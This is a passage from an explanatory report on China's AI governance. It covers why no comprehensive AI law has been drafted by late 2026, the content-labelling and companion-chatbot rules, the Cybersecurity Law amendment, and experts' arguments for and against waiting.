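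Two plans published on 11 May 2026 sounded more urgent. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The standing committee told the bodies responsible to push ahead with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed, according to Legal Daily's *Put Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development First* (2026).

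But the State Council's promise appears in the preface to its plan. The translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* shows that the plan itself names 14 draft laws for submission to the legislature and another 28 in preparation, on subjects from blood donation to aerospace. Neither group includes an AI law.

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted that China still had no unified national AI law. Wang gave no date for a draft in the remarks Caixin reported.

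### What China has done instead

The government has meanwhile kept adding narrower rules. Measures on facial recognition took effect in June 2025, and measures on labelling AI-generated content followed in September.

The labelling measures build on the deep synthesis rules. They require one label that people can see or hear and another hidden in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. The hidden label lets a platform recognise AI content copied from another site and helps investigators trace it. Zhong cites a team at a university in western China that found users were almost 40 percent more likely to question content of unknown origin after the measures took effect. The team also reported that in one case of false news from abroad, tracing those responsible took 12 hours, compared with a previous average of 72. These figures are weak evidence because Zhong gives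 no sample size and the team took part in the tracing. Zhong adds that many short videos, posts and livestreams still contain unlabelled AI content.

In October 2025, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* counts that law among the main pillars of the country's AI governance. The new article, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and monitoring risks. It puts no specific duty on developers. The amendment also raised penalties, which may matter more to developers because the Interim Measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law for punishment. A company that fails to stop prohibited content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially grave.

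In December 2025 the CAC issued draft rules for human-like services, chatbots that act as friends, partners or other companions. Abram links the rules to public concern about apps such as Xingye, made by the Chinese company MiniMax. The draft called for stronger protection of minors, a reminder to users after two hours of continuous conversation, and a human to take over if a user threatened suicide. These measures dealt with risks to the user's own welfare, which the Interim Measures had barely addressed. By autumn 2026 the CAC was treating such products as a separate category, and one of the 133 services it added to its list in September and October offered "human-like interaction".

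### What a general law would add, and why it is late

A statute would give the existing duties more legal force. Agency rules can impose only modest fines, which is why fines under the recommendation rules are capped at 100,000 yuan. Agency rules also carry limited weight in court. Zeng Lin, a lawyer interviewed by Zhong, said judges can use the Interim Measures to decide how careful a provider should have been, but cannot base a copyright ruling on them directly. China's copyright law has no provision on AI training, so an illustrator who sues over training has no clear rule to rely on.

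Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that filing, transparency and security assessment should eventually move from agency rules into higher-ranking law. He also wanted clear rules on who owns data and how developers, providers and users share liability. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University thought the law should focus on a framework setting out which body decides which questions, and by what procedure.

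Zhi nevertheless defended the delay. He argued that AI is used in such different ways that a comprehensive law written now might contain little but vague principles. He would wait until lawmakers understand how the technology develops, how industry uses it and how well the present rules work. Court cases and local experiments could provide some of that knowledge. Abram added that China often regulates one problem at a time and consolidates the rules later, as it has with commercial space activities. Abram also said that the authorities put economic development first and do not want to constrain it too heavily.

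Zhang's theory suggests another reason. She argues that a national law commits the government more firmly than an agency rule does, because more institutions help make and apply it and the government finds it harder to reverse. If so, interim measures suit a leadership that wants to encourage AI companies now and keep the option to tighten control later.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Several of the experts Zhong interviewed raised the Collingridge dilemma, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge: a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, it has become hard to control. Meanwhile, companies have to work out how the separate rules fit together. An app that makes videos from written prompts, for example, already fell under two sets of rules and must now also comply with the labelling measures.
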